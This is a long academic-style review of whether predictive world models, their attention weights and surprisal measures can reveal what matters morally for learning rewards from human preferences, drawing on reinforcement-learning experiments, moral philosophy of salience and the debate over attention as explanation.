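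These repairs separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot, but they do not identify what matters. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) put simple agents in a grid with ordinary floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent rewarded for expected information gain discovered the most states, but it kept testing the ice and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for *empowerment*, a measure of how much its actions control what happens next, stayed where it started. It never died, but it explored almost nothing. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death. Both rewards were computed from learned transition rules, yet one led the agent onto the ice and the other kept it away. Which is right depends on how bad dying is compared with leaving the grid unexplored, and the transition rules do not contain that information.

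VIPER rewards predictable behaviour, but the researchers set the goal when they chose the recordings used to train its video model. The model learned from recordings of experts, whereas a curious agent's model learns from the agent's own experience. A frame is therefore likely under VIPER's model if an expert would probably have produced it. VIPER's agents came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks, and on six robot-arm tasks they beat agents trained on the original reward, which arrived only after a long sequence of actions. These results do not show that predictable behaviour is good in itself, because a model trained on recordings of clumsy robots would have rewarded clumsy behaviour.

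Rewarding predictability alone also caused problems for VIPER. On the robot-arm tasks, the video model assigned a high likelihood to motionless behaviour because little changes between neighbouring frames, and the trained agents rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame helped. In the *Pong* recordings the opponent never scored, so when the agent lost its first point, the scoreboard showed an unfamiliar number and the agent began to play erratically. Escontrela and colleagues explain the general problem with a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but practically nobody will ever see it. Partly for this reason, they add an exploration bonus that rewards novelty. VIPER's full reward therefore combines likelihood and novelty in proportions that the researchers set.

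### When the better predictor is the worse planner

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that when a machine uses a world model to choose actions, better predictions do not always lead to better choices. A model can be good enough for a task without being accurate everywhere, and one that is accurate overall can still be wrong in the few situations the task depends on. They call this *objective mismatch*, because the model is trained to predict accurately in the hope that this will improve the choice of actions.

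Suppose a fan moves the hall curtain through eight positions in a fixed order, and the robot can carry tea fast or slowly. A fast delivery is worth 2 to the household and a slow one 1, while a spill subtracts 10. The robot spills the tea on 30 percent of fast trips and on no slow ones. Its record contains one fast trip for every five slow ones. Model A has learned the curtain's cycle but ignores speed, so it always predicts the average spill rate of 5 percent. Model B has learned how speed affects spills but treats all eight curtain positions as equally likely.

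| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal per trip | 0.29 bits | 3.15 bits |
| Predicted value of driving fast | 1.5 | −1 |
| Predicted value of driving slowly | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed the robot chooses | Fast | Slow |
| True value of that choice | −1 | 1 |

Model A predicts much better than the other model, but it makes the robot spill the tea. The curtain accounts for nearly all the difference in surprisal but doesn't affect the value of a delivery.

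Planning can make such errors worse. *Mismatched No More* (2021) points out that an agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, for instance because the model's predictions there are too optimistic. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed remedies into a taxonomy.

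One remedy is to judge a model by the values it leads to. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build on the *Bellman update*, the standard step for working out how good a state is. It takes the reward now and adds the discounted value v of the state that comes next, averaged over the actions of a policy π and the outcomes that the transition rule allows:

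$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\right]$$

Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they produce the same updates. In the example, model B doesn't include the curtain, but it is equivalent to the real house for every v that doesn't depend on the curtain. If a child likes to hide behind the curtain, v may depend on where the curtain is, in which case model B is no longer equivalent. Whether a model can safely leave something out therefore depends on what its users value.

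Grimm and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity should use that capacity for what is needed in planning. They argue that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games by predicting rewards and values instead of images. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) adds that older methods learn a model without considering its purpose, so the model may capture irrelevant parts of the environment.

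Preference-based learning cannot simply adopt this remedy, because the remedy requires a reward, which the learner is still trying to infer from comparisons. The learner could use its current estimate of the reward, but then a mistake in the estimate would also determine what the model leaves out.

### World models that learn the background

In Hindsight PRIOR's main tests, the world model received an exact description of the simulated robot. A world model that works from camera images must keep some of the information in each image and discard the rest. DreamerV3, a widely used model of this kind, learns partly by reconstructing each image from its compressed state, and training penalizes errors in every pixel, whether it shows the robot or the wallpaper.

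Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects the model's memory. They built a small environment where four actions change the colour, size and shape of a single figure. The figure covers between about 2 and 20 percent of the image, and its position changes at random at every step. They trained DreamerV3 there with random numbers in place of rewards, then trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to read the figure's properties from the model's internal state. They did this both right after the model received an image and after it had predicted 15 further steps without new images. Guessing would get the shape right 25 percent of the time.

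| Distraction | Shape read correctly from a new image | After 15 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| None: fixed position, plain background | 100% | 100% |
| Random position, plain background | 99.9% | 67.6% |
| Random position, random video frames | 69.4% | 29.0% |
| Random position, video played in order | 78.0% | 27.0% |

With random video frames, the model still retained the figure's colour almost perfectly and its size fairly well, so it did not lose all information about the figure. In another version, with 20 possible backgrounds, a probe identified the current background from DreamerV3's internal state 82.4 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance.

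This is strong evidence that a world model can keep irrelevant detail in place of what its users need. It is weaker evidence against prediction itself, because the random backgrounds did not help the model predict. The model kept them because it had to reconstruct them. *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in models that infer a robot's actions from unlabelled video. When the video contains distractions, these models tend to encode whatever varies most, and the resulting policies fell from 24 to 8 percent of an expert's performance.

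Zhang and colleagues' own system, StarWM, comes closer to testing the view itself. It reconstructs in detail only the parts of the image that an attention module selects, and by default that module learns without reward. Its two training signals favour whatever the agent's actions change and whatever stays consistent over time. In the small environment with random video frames, StarWM still got the shape right 99.6 percent of the time after 15 imagined steps. It did much worse when the task depended on something the agent did not directly control.

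In Cartpole, the agent must swing up a pole by moving the cart beneath it. With a video playing in the background, StarWM's attention settled near the ends of the track, and the agent scored about 308. When the researchers also trained the attention to predict reward, it moved to the cart and pole, and the score rose to 771. The same change raised the score from 391 to 789 in a task where a robot arm must reach a fixed target. But it lowered the score from 453 to 405 in a task where a cheetah runs, probably because the agent's own body is nearly all that matters there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model with only observations "cannot tell whether predictable but uncontrollable content matters for the task". They describe how strongly to favour predictable content as "a prior held by the designer".

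*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) filters the image before DreamerV3 encodes it. The system predicts an attention map over an eight-by-eight grid, dims the patches with low attention, and reconstructs only the filtered image. To stop it from dimming everything, Islam and Huber also train it to guess the agent's last action. They compared it with plain DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each. When a random video frame filled the background at every step, TaskSense had a mean score of 490, against 397 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds, where there is little to filter out, filtering lowered the mean score from 777 to 708. Most of that drop came from one running task, where the score fell from 724 to 474. Islam and Huber acknowledge that they treat relevance to control as relevance to the task, and that the attention may settle on the wrong features when the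 two differ.

The most direct way to show that relevance depends on the goal is to change the goal while keeping the scene the same. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models with Configurable Perception* that an object can be the target under one instruction and a distraction under another. Their model, ConfigWM, therefore uses a text description of the task to select what to encode. They tested it in three environments with up to eight extra moving objects that looked like the target. With all eight present, ConfigWM kept 83.8 percent of the success rate it had without them, while the other methods kept 42.0 percent on average, even though they had trained on equally cluttered scenes. ConfigWM's encoder learned from pairs of cluttered and clean images that showed which object counted, which is a great deal of help, but on this view a model needs help of that kind.

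### Explaining an outcome without valuing it

The credit-assignment method of Corcoll and colleagues separates events from values in this way, because its explanations of an outcome do not depend on the outcome's value. An *Explanatory World Model* produces these explanations, and in their experiments it is the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Three recorded games of Crafter show how the two parts fit together. Each game ended with a reward of 4 points: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The method first moved the reward back to those three achievements, then passed some of it to the earlier steps that had made them possible. Placing a table and making a pickaxe received some credit this way, though they had earned no points themselves. Wood ended up with the largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8 points, because the later achievements depended on it. The dynamics can show that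 wood was worth much more than its own half point, but only because the game already awarded points for swords and stone.

The method's advantage on long chains of events also appeared in WordCraft, where players combine items to make new ones. Every method solved tasks that needed two combinations, but only the explanatory method solved those that needed three.

The explanations may not come from the dynamics alone, since a language model has already learned from human writing what pickaxes are for. When Corcoll and colleagues replaced the descriptions of videos with anonymous codes in a recommendation task, their method did worse than ordinary step-by-step rewards. They also tried six prompts with different standards for a good explanation, such as simplicity or breadth, and got different results. So even if an explanation doesn't depend on the reward, it depends on what the explainer has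 already learned and on the standard used to judge explanations.

In one experiment, Corcoll and colleagues turned the explanations into a reward. For a recommender at a global streaming service, they defined *reach* as the number of later events that a recommendation helped to bring about. A model trained on reach reproduced 3.75 times as many of the service's logged recommendations as the baseline did, and it also did better on measures of further streaming. But a podcast that a listener loves could have the same reach as one that keeps the listener awake half the night. This reward uses influence as a proxy for value, so someone would have to check separately whether listeners were glad of that influence.

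### Predicting people without learning their values

So far the transition rules have described robots, curtains and games, but a world model could also include the people in the house. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that even a model good enough to predict everything a person does would not be enough to reveal what that person values.

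They treat behaviour as the result of a reward R, which is what the person cares about, and a planner p, which turns that reward into actions and includes the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and many different pairs of R and p produce the same policy. Suppose the person in the bedroom silences the alarm three times every morning and then runs for the bus. The person may value sleep above a calm morning and plan perfectly. They may want a calm morning but lack the willpower to get up at seven o'clock. Or they may hate lying in and reliably choose what is worst by their own standards. All three accounts can predict the same behaviour every morning, so observing more mornings will not show which is right.

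Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be. In one, the person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for following π. In another, the person gets −1 for following π and always does the worst thing available. In a third, the person wants nothing and just follows π. Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A true account is more complicated because it also has to distinguish the parts of the behaviour that reflect goals from those that are mistakes. A machine that adopted the second account would work against everything the person appears to want.

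Their own conclusion is fairly hopeful. To infer values from behaviour, a learner needs *normative assumptions* about how the two are related. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but they can be simple. People make them about one another all the time, for instance when they take a complaint as a sign that something is wrong. Preference-based learning also relies on one, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people more often choose the clip they think is better. If everyone chose the worse clip, the formula would fit their choices equally well, but the learned reward would be reversed. The proof by Skalse and colleagues that enough comparisons determine the reward depends on the same assumption.

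Another assumption of this kind is that people care about the states a world model attends to. It may be reasonable for many household tasks, but it concerns people's values, so even perfect predictions would not confirm it.

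## The view that moral importance cannot be read from how events unfold

A right act and a wrong one can look the same from start to finish. Suppose a world model receives camera footage, audio, and payroll records from a large house and predicts the next minute. In each row below, the model records the same scene whichever version is true.

| What the model records | Innocent version | Wrong version |
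|---|---|---|
| On a wet evening, a guest takes a black umbrella from the stand and leaves | It is the guest's own | It belongs to a stranger |
| A carer washes a sedated patient | The patient agreed to it the day before | The patient refused |
| A son tells his mother, "I locked the back door" | He did | He knows that he didn't |
| A lodger walks past a man lying on the sofa and phones nobody | The man is asleep | The man has collapsed, and the lodger knows it |
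| Every day, an employer pays a cleaner £2 less than the full wage | The cleaner agreed to pay for lunch | The employer is stealing |
| A family fills its glasses from the tap | The water is clean | It contains a little lead, and the landlord knows |

Most guests take an umbrella when it rains. If the model gives this a probability of 0.95, taking one has a surprisal of 0.07 bits, and the entropy beforehand is 0.29 bits. Both numbers are the same whether the guest takes their own umbrella or a stranger's. Ownership has no predictive influence either, because the guest walks off into the rain in both cases. Evidence of the theft may appear an hour later, when the stranger searches the stand, but the stranger may also assume that the umbrella is still on the bus. A model with a record of who brought which umbrella could distinguish the two cases from the start.

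The carer washes the patient at eight every morning, so surprisal and entropy are low. A patient who was awake and had refused would probably pull away or shout, but a sedated one does neither. If the record also includes the previous day's conversation, the influence of the patient's answer on the forecast depends on what the carers do with refusals. If they wash 95 percent of the patients who agree and 5 percent of those who refuse, changing the answer changes the forecast by about 3.8 bits, and washing someone who refused has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. If they wash everyone regardless, the answer has no influence and the washing has low surprisal, so both measures are lowest when carers ignore refusals most.

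The son's words are the same in both versions, so a model that records only the conversation must give them the same scores. Those scores may well be low. If sons say yes to this question nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits and a yes has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, whether or not it is true. An honest "No, I forgot" has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, so a method that selects surprising statements would pick out the honest answer. The lie doesn't change the next minute, since the mother goes to bed either way. It could show up in the data if a burglar came, or if a microphone by the door had recorded no key turning.

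The lodger does hardly anything that can be scored. People usually walk on, so surprisal and entropy are low. Predictive influence is high, because a phone call would have brought an ambulance and changed the forecast a great deal. But it is just as high in the innocent version, since an ambulance would also have come for a man who was only asleep. A model that had seen the man fall would have a better chance of telling the two cases apart, although the high surprisal would come from the fall rather than from the lodger's behavior.

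Stealing from the cleaner becomes easier to predict the longer it goes on. Under Laplace's rule, an event that has happened in all *n* trials so far has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of happening again. The first deduction therefore has a surprisal of 1 bit and the hundredth about 0.014 bits, while the entropy of the forecast falls from 1 bit to 0.08. The hundredth theft is morally no better than the first. It also has very little influence on the forecast, because the other 99 days support the same forecast without it. The start of the practice and the £200 the cleaner has lost by then do leave a trace.

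The lead eventually leaves the clearest trace because it harms children's brains, and a model with medical records and a ten-year horizon might even learn that the harm is irreversible. But each glass of water looks like the one before it and changes nothing in the next minute. One day accounts for about 0.03 percent of ten years' exposure, so credit assignment would have to attribute the harm to 3,650 days, none of which stands out.

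Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Every pair in the table follows this rule, so a complete enough record would contain the difference that matters. But it would also contain many other differences, such as which hand the guest used, and a prediction score does not rank differences by how much they matter morally.

The table does not show that hard-to-notice wrongs are common. Many wrongs are easy to notice because the victims protest, and societies add alarms, fines and apologies partly to make wrongs more noticeable. But these signs probably depend on whether the victim is in a position to complain, so a model that relied on them would tend to overlook wrongs done to people like the sedated patient and the cleaner.

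### Learning what to look for

People have to learn which differences matter. In *Moral Literacy*, the Tanner lectures at Stanford, Herman (1997) describes moral literacy as a learned capacity to acquire moral knowledge and use it in judgement and action. Knowing facts is not enough. In Herman's example, a person may know the titles and dates of famous operas, but anyone who can't tell Mozart from Verdi by ear is not musically literate. Similarly, a guest might know who brought which umbrella without seeing that this matters when taking one.

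Herman's earlier book *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) explains why this learning must come before judgement. Immanuel Kant's test for an action asks whether the agent could will that everyone act on the same principle. The agent has to state the principle first, and the result depends on what the statement includes. The guest could state it as "I will take an umbrella when it rains", which passes easily, or as "I will take other people's things when it suits me", which fails. The test applies only to the principle as stated, so the guest cannot use it to choose between the two.

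Herman concludes that agents need *rules of moral salience*, which they acquire through moral education. These rules pick out the features of a situation that call for moral attention, such as ownership, deception or someone's distress, but they are not themselves duties. A rule about ownership doesn't forbid taking a stranger's umbrella in an emergency, but a guest who has learned it will see that taking the umbrella needs a justification. The argument applies to other tests as well as Kant's. A learned reward, for example, also scores only the features its encoder has kept.

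A defender of the prediction-based view could answer that a predictive model can learn anything people learn. Children learn that ownership matters partly by noticing which acts get them into trouble, and a model that predicts trouble would have to represent ownership. Language models may pick up many such rules from human writing, as tests of moral sensitivity try to establish. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines cannot acquire the rules. But the model would be learning from a record of how people treat one another, and Herman stresses that upbringing also passes on values from unjust institutions. If a household saw nothing wrong with underpaying its cleaners, a model could predict every scolding there without ever learning to pay attention to wages.

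### Noticing as a judgement about what matters

Two people who learned the same rules may still notice different things. In *Salience and what matters*, Archer describes someone on a blind date who is so attracted to the other person that they don't notice that person being rude to the waiter. It seems fair to criticise this failure, even though nobody can decide to find rudeness salient the way they can decide to raise an arm. People can train their attention over the years, but Archer thinks the criticism is about the failure to notice, whatever training came before it.

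Archer's solution is to compare salience with belief. People cannot choose their beliefs at will either, but they are still responsible for them, because a belief is a person's own judgment about what is true. In cases like the blind date, salience is a judgment about what matters. Someone who finds the date's looks more salient than the rudeness is treating looks as more important, at least for that evening. Archer adds that this momentary judgment comes from a person's longer-standing view of what matters, which explains why a lapse seems less serious when it is out of character.

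If Archer is right, this kind of salience is very different from predictive salience. A world model could forecast the whole evening, including the waiter's expression, without treating the rudeness as bad. But Archer's account cannot cover everything people notice. Archer applies it only to cases where people hold one another responsible, and a loud bang grabs almost anyone's attention, whatever they value. Some of what a judge notices in a clip will be more like the bang, and surprisal may be a fair guide to those things.

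*Virtue and Salience* (Chappell and Yetter-Chappell, 2016) defines salience more simply, as an involuntary pull on attention. Most people shown a black-and-white picture of a fruit bowl with one yellow banana will look at the banana. But the pull depends on the observer, and a creature that responded to circles instead of colours might look at the oranges.

Chappell and Yetter-Chappell use this idea to address a puzzle from Peter Singer. It would be monstrous to let a child drown in a pond to avoid ruining one's clothes, but people who buy luxuries when the same money could save a distant child do not seem monstrous, even if they ought to give the money away. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell explain that a child drowning in front of someone fully engages whatever concern that person has, so a person who still does nothing must have very little. A distant child's need engages that concern less,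 so ignoring it reveals less about a person's character. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants were less willing to give a victim what they believed were electric shocks the closer the victim was.

This explanation of the puzzle depends on the difference between salience and importance. The two children's lives may matter equally, even though one child is much harder to ignore. Salience also affects what people notice when they label clips for a learned reward, so they may react strongly to a cup that breaks in view and hardly at all to a worse harm off screen.

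Chappell and Yetter-Chappell also argue that some virtues consist partly in what a person finds salient. On their view, modest people can know exactly how good they are, as long as their merits do not keep coming to mind, whereas Julia Driver had argued that modest people must underestimate themselves. In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl similarly argues that someone who knows what others have done for them but gives it no attention is not grateful. Attention alone is not enough for gratitude, though. In an example Watzl takes from Nicolas Bommarito, a teenager influenced by Nietzsche pays attention to his parents' support but sees it as a sign of weakness. Similarly, an attention weight can show that a model used something, but not whether that thing was good or bad.

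### True beliefs in a bad order

Munton (2025), in *Priority and Prejudice*, argues that prejudice can arise purely from how a person prioritises, orders or neglects information. Munton's earlier article, *Prejudice as the misattribution of salience*, uses the term *salience structure* for the pattern of which information is easy to access and which is not. On this account, a person is prejudiced against a group when this structure is unduly organised around that group, even if the information is accurate and well founded.

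Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* illustrates this with Mary, for whom the word "Muslim" readily brings to mind terrorist attacks that were in the news. Her beliefs about the attacks may be accurate, and she may have equally accurate and more favourable beliefs about Muslims that come to mind less easily. Watzl gives a similar example of someone reading job applications who dwells on the weak parts of some applicants' CVs and the strong parts of others'. Salience can also differ between texts with the same content. *Salience Perspectives* considers two newspaper articles that offer the same information under different headlines, and argues that such a difference in salience can matter morally.

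A world model could have the same fault. Cleaners move things, so attending to the cleaner helps a model predict where objects will end up. Suppose a judge dislikes a clip in which a vase breaks. If the predicted return is negative, Hindsight PRIOR gives the largest penalty to the steps that received the most attention, which may be those where the cleaner appears. In that case, the learned reward would penalize the cleaner's presence until other labels corrected it, even if every prediction were accurate.

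Munton classes undue organisation as an epistemic fault, a fault in how someone handles information, so defenders of the prediction-based view have a possible reply. Hear This Idea connects Munton's work with *cognitive flexibility*, the ability to form true beliefs reliably in many contexts, which prejudice may undermine. A model that had to predict well in many households might therefore rely less on the cleaner in its predictions. That would be an improvement, but the model still would not learn from it that the cleaner's missing wages deserved more attention than the vase.

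### Evidence that attention finds moral features

Most of the examples so far have shown attention going to the wrong features, but there is also evidence that it often goes to the right ones. Vance and Werner (2022) claim in *Attentional Moral Perception* that people's perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to morally relevant features, and that changing where attention goes can change moral judgements and decisions. These claims do not depend on the more controversial one that people literally see wrongness. Attention to ordinary features, such as a person's wince or the fact that the light was red when a car hit a pedestrian, helps people recognise the wrong.

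The leading example comes from the philosopher Laurence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman with two full shopping bags is standing nearby. Both see her, but only Joan is distinctly aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Joan can offer her seat without consulting a moral theory. If people often notice such things, and machines could learn to attend as people do, attention might help identify morally important moments.

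Several experiments support the first claim. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, so briefly that participants could barely see them. Participants recognised moral words, such as "justice" and "victim", faster and more often than other words of similar length and frequency. The moral words were also more arousing and more extreme, but that did not fully explain the difference. Anderson and colleagues showed people neutral faces with captions describing bad behaviour, such as throwing a chair at a classmate, or good or neutral behaviour. They then showed each eye a different picture, which makes the two pictures alternate in awareness. Faces that had been paired with bad behaviour stayed in awareness longer.

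Eye-tracking evidence also supports this view. People who watched a moral wrong tended to look more at the victim than at the wrongdoer. In a study by Garon and colleagues, participants faced everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet. Those who looked more often at the faces in the pictures gave justifications for their choices that rated higher on a standard scoring system. This held for both autistic and non-autistic participants.

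The best evidence for the second claim comes from an experiment on generosity by Teoh and colleagues. Participants had either 1.5 or 10 seconds to accept or reject a way of dividing money with an anonymous partner. Under time pressure, their generosity depended strongly on whether they looked first at their own payoff or their partner's. In some trials, the researchers chose at random which payoff participants had to view first, and this also changed how generous they were. With 10 seconds, the first look had no effect. The contractors who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds, so whatever caught their eye first may have affected some of their answers.

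Vance and Werner also cite a study of cheating, but it fits their view less well. Hochman and colleagues asked participants which half of a screen had more dots. Some trials paid for accuracy, while others paid for choosing a particular side, so a wrong answer could earn more. Participants looked less at the dots that gave away the right answer both when they had an incentive to cheat and when they answered wrongly. Vance and Werner count this as support because attention varied with a morally relevant feature and correlated with participants' behavior. But their attention shifted away from that feature, so a learner that copied where they looked would give less weight to the evidence of cheating just when they were cheating.

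### Whether attention is enough

Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, agrees that attention is important but argues that memory and background knowledge explain most of these results. People who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" more quickly because related words activate one another in memory. The moral words in the first experiment were also related. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about fashion and transport, and found the same advantage for words like "pyjamas" and "car". The original experiment therefore gives little support for a special sensitivity to morality.

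Toribio attributes the result with faces to a general bias towards negative information, and knows of no experiment that tried to repeat it with non-social negative information. This objection is weaker because, in a passage that Vance and Werner quote, Anderson and colleagues report that faces paired with bad social behaviour also stayed in awareness longer than faces paired with good or bad non-social information. The effect may still reflect wariness of people who could be dangerous, but a bias towards anything negative does not seem to explain it.

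Toribio argues more broadly that something must direct attention. The red light in the traffic accident is morally significant only to someone who has learned what red lights mean. Toribio therefore adopts Munton's idea of a salience structure. Prejudiced people organise information unduly around social categories, while morally sensitive people organise it appropriately around moral ones. On this view, as on Herman's, people attend well because they have learned what matters.

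In *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, Hutton (2023) accepts that attention helps people notice morally relevant features, but denies that it can explain how they know right from wrong. Many of the relevant facts cannot be seen. For example, a listener needs to know about social relations and changing usage to judge a remark containing a racist *dog whistle*, a coded message that sounds innocent to outsiders. Attention also supplies only non-moral facts, such as that someone is in pain, and Hutton doubts that any list of such facts entails a moral conclusion, except in a few trivial cases.

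Hutton's other example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed that social progress could justify executions. He watched one in Paris, heard the severed heads drop into the box, and concluded that no theory of progress could justify it. Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, so closer attention to those facts would not explain why he gave up his theory. In principle, he could have predicted everything that happened at the scaffold, and seeing it would still have changed his mind about what was right.

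Hutton attributes the change to emotion. Tolstoy's horror at the execution made it seem wrong, and this horror could conflict with what he already believed. Emotions can respond to memories and background knowledge as well as to what a person sees. They also direct attention, so the pattern that Vance and Werner describe may itself be an effect of emotion. This is a plausible account of Tolstoy, but emotions need training too. Hutton acknowledges that some people learn to feel negative moral emotions towards harmless but unusual sexual preferences.

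Neither critic disputes that attention can change moral decisions, and the experiment on generosity supports that claim well. The claim that people's attention tends to go to what matters holds in a weaker form, for people who have already learned what to look for. They often look at faces, which often show distress. This would help with a patient who is awake and flinches, but not with the sedated patient, whose face looks the same whether she agreed or refused. These experiments also don't show that people look at the states a predictive model would rely on. Showing that would require tracking people's eyes as they judge or play. A model that learns only from a robot's positions and movements has had none of the moral education that guides people's attention, so its attention could match theirs only by coincidence.

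## Do attention weights and saliency maps show what a model relies on?

Hindsight PRIOR needs a world model's attention to reflect what the model's predictions depend on, whether or not that attention resembles a person's. An explanation of a model is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on. Suppose the delivery robot's world model predicts a left turn at the fork and gives most of its attention to the moment when the robot loaded breakfast. This would make sense to anyone who knows the household, but the model may have based its prediction on the angle of the front wheels. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, call an explanation *plausible* if it makes sense to people, and stress that a plausible explanation need not be faithful.

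### The debate over attention

Two papers from 2019 started the debate, both using text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, store a summary at each word, and then use attention to combine the summaries.

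"Attention is not Explanation" compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly, and with the effect of leaving the word out. On a set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. At 0.37, the two measures rank about 69 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation between attention and the effect of leaving words out was about 0.3. On nearly every dataset, gradients and the effects of leaving words out agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

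In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrence lowers the correlation, because the summary at one word can contain information about all the others. A high weight on "waste" is a weight on the summary at that point in the review. Transformers also mix their inputs. After the first layer, a world model's representation of the fork may already include information about the breakfast, so a later layer that attends to the fork may be using information about the loading.

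Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. For one negative review, the model had attended mostly to "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output, 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive. Shuffling the original weights at random moved that output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts in every dataset, they found very different weights that barely changed the output. The main exception was a set of hospital records in which a few words strongly indicated diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, moving its attention away from those words did change the output.

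In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the weights show how much the attention layer's own inputs matter, whatever those inputs contain. They removed an input by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others to add up to 1, then ran the final part of the model again. Removing the input with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But the two effects were often almost equal in size, even when the two weights were as much as 0.4 apart. On each of four datasets, the model's decision stayed the same after either removal for at least 84 percent of documents.

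Serrano and Smith explain this partly by repetition, since several sentences in a question may each be enough to show that it is about sport. They therefore removed inputs one after another until the decision changed. When they started with the highest attention weight and worked down, they usually needed fewer removals than when they removed inputs in random order. Ranking the inputs by gradient often took fewer still, and in 10 of 16 models it beat the attention ranking on more than half of the texts. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

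### The reply and its stricter tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had found but rejected their argument from alternative weights. A typical film review in the data has 179 words, which the model has to combine into a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result. This shows that other explanations are possible, but the model still computed one particular set of weights. Jain and Wallace had also changed the weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones.

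Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest retrains the model with the same attention weight on every word. On two sets of news texts, this barely lowered the scores, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test trains the same model from several random starting points to see how much its attention weights vary from that alone. They varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

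In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. In the fourth, they trained an adversary, a complete model that learns to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They found such adversaries, but the adversaries' weights were closer to the original model's than the ones Jain and Wallace had constructed. The table gives the simple model's scores with each set of weights, on a scale from 0 to 1.

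| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from reviews | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights were better than equal weights on all four tasks, so they contained information about which words mattered. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, which suggests that they were not an equally good explanation. On the anaemia task, however, they did as well as the original weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) fairly summarizes the reply's conclusion that attention is not the one true account of a prediction, but that the experiments had not ruled it out as an explanation.

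The adversaries may also depend on the task being easy. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversaries trained for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another did not learn to attend differently. A world model has to predict a whole state instead of a yes or no, so it may leave less room for alternative weights. That would make its attention more stable, though stable weights can still be unfaithful.

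### What interventions have added

Later work has relied more on changing a model and observing the effect. Kadem and Zheng describe studies that switched off a transformer's *attention heads*, the parallel attention calculations within each layer. When researchers removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time, most removals made little difference. This suggests that averaging attention weights across all heads, or all layers, includes weights from many heads that hardly affect the output. A head whose removal has little effect isn't necessarily useless, though, because another head may do the same job.

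Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested the opposite change by raising the attention that small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation. In one of the models, OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions had usually done more damage than replacing as many other words, so its predictions did depend on them. The intervention increased average attention to the chosen words by 16 to 24 percent at a distance of five *tokens*, the words or pieces of words a language model reads. Performance did not change significantly in two models. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, and a fourth model got worse, although that result came from only two random seeds.

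Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's computation but doesn't determine how well the model performs. They argue that a preposition helps through the information the model has stored at the preposition's position. That may be right, but the intervention is weak evidence for it. Training has already tuned the weights for good predictions, so a modest change in either direction should have little effect on average, even for weights the model needs. Removing a word's contribution altogether would be a better test of whether the model relies on it.

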